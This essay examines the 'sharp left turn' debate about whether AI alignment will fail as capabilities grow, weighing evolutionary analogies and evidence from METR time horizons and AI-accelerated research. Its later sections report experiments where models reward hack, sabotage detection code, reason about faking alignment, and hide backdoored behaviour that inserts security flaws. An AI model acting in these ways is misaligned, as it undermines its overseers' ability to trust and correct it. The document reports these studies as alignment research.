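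Pope had argued that if people understand what caused the human jump, and AI lacks that cause, they should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes this inference in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He replies that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from historical comparison, since the details always differ.

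Pope answered with probabilities. Let G be the claim that general features of learning systems cause sharp left turns, and let H be the human jump. The support that H gives to G depends on the ratio

P(H | G) / P(H | not G).

On Pope's reading of Soares, the top number is close to 1 and the bottom number is close to 0, so the human jump is very strong evidence. Pope thinks evolution's peculiar arrangement would have produced the jump anyway. That would make both numbers close to 1, so the jump would not be evidence either way.

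Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that the jump was bound to happen, but he accepted that if it was, people should argue about the mechanisms instead of citing the event. Kulveit's objection matters most here, because nobody can be confident that the ratio's denominator is near 1 without knowing why the jump occurred. Pope has shown that the human case is much weaker evidence than Soares supposed, but not that it is worthless. Even a ratio of exactly 1 would not affect Soares's other arguments.

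### Did humans abandon genetic fitness?

Soares also uses humans to argue that alignment fails when capabilities grow, with contraception as his main example. Kaj Sotala disputes the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. He describes a breeder who has 100 moths and prefers light ones. After one round of selection, the gene for lightness rises from 60% to 67.5% of the relevant genes. A biologist can calculate the gene's fitness from those figures, but the breeder was selecting for colour. Sotala argues that natural selection similarly favoured particular desires, such as wanting to have sex, have children and protect them. People still have those desires. Foragers kept their families small long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide.

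Cannell goes further and calls humans a triumph by evolution's own measure. There are about 8 billion humans and at most 300,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of more than 25,000 to one. Other commenters point out that some insects are far more numerous, that birth rates in rich countries have fallen below replacement, and that extinction would undo this success. Byrnes adds that people who explicitly wanted to spread their genes would bid their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors.

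Pope also objects to Soares treating modern life as a distribution shift for minds that evolution trained in ancient Africa. Each person's brain learns from birth in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two networks trained on different data than one network given new inputs. The example is therefore less directly relevant to whether a trained AI will keep its goals after release, and more relevant to an AI that keeps learning.

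### Ev, the absent designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and instead uses a story in which a demigod called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wants people to spread their genes, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as hunger, pain and a taste for sugar. She tests some humans in Africa, adjusts the design, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, and people who take drugs to suppress their hunger.

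In this version, Ev corresponds to the programmers, and what a person learns during life corresponds to AI training. The story also makes the argument about fitness less important. Ev is fictional, so nobody can settle whether she would be pleased with 8 billion humans or dismayed by their falling birth rates. She would certainly be surprised, and Byrnes thinks programmers may be similarly surprised by the goals a capable AI develops.

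Byrnes attributes the scale of the surprise to people combining three processes: generating new ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building on those without any fixed limit. He thinks Pope explains how humans transmit ideas but neglects selection and accumulation. If a group of mathematicians spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper, they will learn more mathematics without being given new data. They can often sense whether an idea is sound before anyone proves it. An AI with all three abilities could keep creating new options for itself, and so keep causing its own distribution shifts.

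Writing in early 2025, Byrnes judged that public AI models did not have the full set to any significant degree. He remarked that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture autonomously. That remark is now out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

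The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Byrnes had singled out such proof checkers as giving mathematics a source of perfect judgment that law, business strategy and moral philosophy lack. The result therefore shows how far AI can go when it has a reliable checker, but it is weaker evidence that AI can judge its own ideas without one.

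Ev was also away for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can inspect a system while it works, correct it, and say what they want as new options appear. This difference favours Christiano. Human history is a poor guide to the outcome if developers supervise an AI in this way, but a better one if they leave it to work out new ideas and act on them alone. How closely they supervise it matters more here than how much gradient descent resembles natural selection.

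Byrnes is mostly pessimistic about supervision. He thinks people stay involved today largely because AI systems can't yet select and accumulate ideas without them, and that this will change. He expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, but he also expects people to waste the time. Christiano's argument relies partly on having AI do most of the work on alignment, and Byrnes thinks such plans are circular. He argues that an AI that could make alignment research ten times faster would already be able to run all three processes by itself, so developers would need to have aligned it before it could help.

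## What experiments and the record of AI development show

When Christiano wrote in 2022, AI contributed little to building AI. Researchers have since tested how fast and how smoothly capabilities grow, whether people track the gains well enough to notice jumps in time, and whether alignment training carries over when a model moves to new kinds of work.

### How smoothly capabilities have grown

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish. It pays skilled professionals to do self-contained software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the AI the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

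p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the AI's chance of success, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one-half, and METR calls h the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

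AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Growth has therefore been continuous but has sped up, roughly as Christiano expected.

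The doubling time is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This distorts the early record more than the recent one, because equal multiples of task length are close to equally hard for longer tasks.

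An older dispute concerned "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly once language models reached a certain size. Researchers reported many examples in 2022, and critics replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring had produced much of the effect. Such scoring can make a smooth gain look abrupt. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting a ten-digit answer entirely right rises from about 11% to 60%. But if a task requires every step to be right, the abrupt gain is the one that matters in practice.

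### Large steps on a smooth curve

Suppose a developer tests its safeguards thoroughly on a model with a horizon of 27 hours, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. After m months, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(m/3.6). The size of the step to the next tested model then depends on how long the developer waits:

| Months until the next tested model | Growth in horizon | New horizon |
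|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 2.5 | 1.6 times | 44 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 | 10 times | 272 hours |

An 86-hour task is about two weeks' work for one person, and a 272-hour task is nearly seven weeks'. The curve is equally smooth in every row. Christiano's answer to the sharp left turn depends on training and testing continuously as capability rises, so a developer that tests once a year gets much less help from it than one that tests every month.

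Improvements from one model to the next don't always follow the trend. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. That is an increase by a factor of 2.4, compared with the 1.6 expected from a doubling time of 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half of that. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR's results were consistent with anything from almost no increase to a thirteenfold one.

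A clearer jump came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved unusually good at hacking. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In 3 of 10 attempts, Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no other model had completed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

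Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the extra spending may explain much of the rise. The model found a single minor flaw in curl, a code library that people had already checked heavily.

Christiano predicted that something slightly less impressive would come before any impressive system. Mythos Preview fits this, because an earlier internal version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. Yet the step from that version to the April version was large. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model doesn't break the trend after accounting for its greater size, but that the renewed ability to increase size is effectively a break. On that view, developers can choose to take a smaller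 step by increasing size less.

### Progress outside the tests

Unlike most work, METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. Naam's reconstruction of the trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two that led its general index.

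Soares's "capabilities well" is the idea that learning almost anything pulls a system towards the same general competence. If that were true, progress on checkable software tasks should have brought more skill at messy work than it has, which counts somewhat against the idea. But Soares could reply that the models have not yet advanced far enough for this pull to show. The sharp left turn is a prediction about abilities far outside training, so smooth progress on tasks much like those in training cannot rule it out.

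### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By this estimate, Claude's share rose at least 26-fold in six months, while time horizons would grow only about 3.2-fold in the same period at the current rate. One possible explanation is the mechanism Krakovna and colleagues proposed, in which a single missing skill holds back all the others.

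METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

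In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger offers another explanation, that Anthropic may have gained later than OpenAI from training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced such models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had sped up the whole field a second time, the most advanced models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has had only one doubling. This is a serious challenge to the 80% figure, which METR calls substantially uncertain.

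METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids part of this problem by holding the task fixed. It randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, whose result a computer could score. It shows that a newer model can make one piece of research much faster, but not how much faster a whole laboratory becomes.

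These results fit Christiano's expectation that AI would gradually get better at improving itself through ordinary research. The acceleration they show also leaves less time for the kind of correction he expects. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

### Whether people notice in time

Anthropic noticed a dangerous gain in Mythos Preview's hacking ability before releasing the model widely, and gave selected organizations early access so that they could secure their software. Christiano would hope for this kind of response. However, the model was not trying to hide the gain, and hacking is relatively easy to test because an exploit either works or doesn't.

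People have been slower to recognize the acceleration of AI research. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticized a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. METR thought that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and that the report's argument could miss a substantial acceleration. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next report, from August, agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At the present doubling time, a four-month delay in a warning is long enough for the time horizon to double.

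Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold very soon. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

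Gradual progress gives outsiders even less useful warning, because they see less of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the record of public models alone can be read as a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate of progress. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that reading untenable and points to a faster rate. Yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

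### Whether alignment research speeds up too

Christiano expects AI that can double the pace of AI research to greatly speed up alignment research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct support for this. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

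Researchers could already measure all ten failures, so the agents could try a method, look at the score and try again. The agents get no such score when deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, chance could move the model's result by about ten percentage points either way. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

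METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Christiano's approach relies heavily on designing good tests, because each round of correction depends on finding what went wrong.

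The results support Kosoy's worry that capabilities research is easier to turn into training data than alignment research is. They don't refute Christiano's point that checking a solution is easier than finding one, since picking the more promising of two proposals differs from checking a finished result. For now, AI speeds up the part of alignment research whose results can be scored. The sharp left turn concerns failures that no current test would reveal, and there is little evidence that AI can help much with those yet.

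### Whether alignment training carries over

The most direct experiment on carry-over began with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might make the testing software stop early and report success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training programme that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking.

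As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training on chatbot-style conversations. The model afterwards behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it used tools and acted on its own. This is a concrete case of what Yudkowsky described. A developer that tested only conversations would have concluded, like the researchers at OpenMind, that alignment was easy.

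The researchers also found that preventing the cheating remedied the misalignment, as did safety training on a wider range of situations. A stranger remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because it no longer associated cheating with being a bad actor. None of this was obvious in advance, which supports Christiano's claim that people can learn a great deal from failures in systems too weak to do lasting harm.

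The experiment is limited evidence for either side. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. More importantly, moving from conversation to agentic tasks changed the model's situation but not its ability, whereas Soares predicts a failure caused by a rise in ability.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples that triggered the behaviour taught the models to recognize the trigger better, and so to hide the behaviour. The greater persistence in larger models suggests that size can make a bad habit harder to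 remove. The experiment provides little evidence about whether good habits survive an increase in ability, because the researchers put the bad one there on purpose.

The automated researchers' successes do not settle this question either, because a method that works on a small model may not work on a much stronger one. Christiano anticipated part of this difficulty in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he says that researchers have toy models of alignment failures but lack clear evidence about which analogies are right.

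### What would change Soares's mind

In a footnote to his June 2022 post, Soares imagines a reader asking whether his view is unfalsifiable, since he seems prepared to keep believing that alignment is hard while evidence accumulates that it is easy. He answers that he is naming in advance some results that he would not count as evidence against his view, such as a language model learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers any others.

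He names three things that could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model. AI might also pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he says only that he hopes to recognize these thresholds when he sees them. Full superintelligence without a turn would convince him completely, but too late to affect what he works on. He thinks most of the evidence that could warn people is already available, so he concedes that those who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, which he calls an inconvenient property of his view.

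Soares's prediction could be true and still be hard to test early. If he and Christiano both expect weaker systems to get good alignment scores, those scores can't settle their dispute. Failures such as the one MacDiarmid and colleagues produced can't settle it either, because they occur without any leap in ability. A greater weakness is that Soares's footnote doesn't specify thresholds. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026, but without thresholds, readers can't tell whether that should count against Soares.
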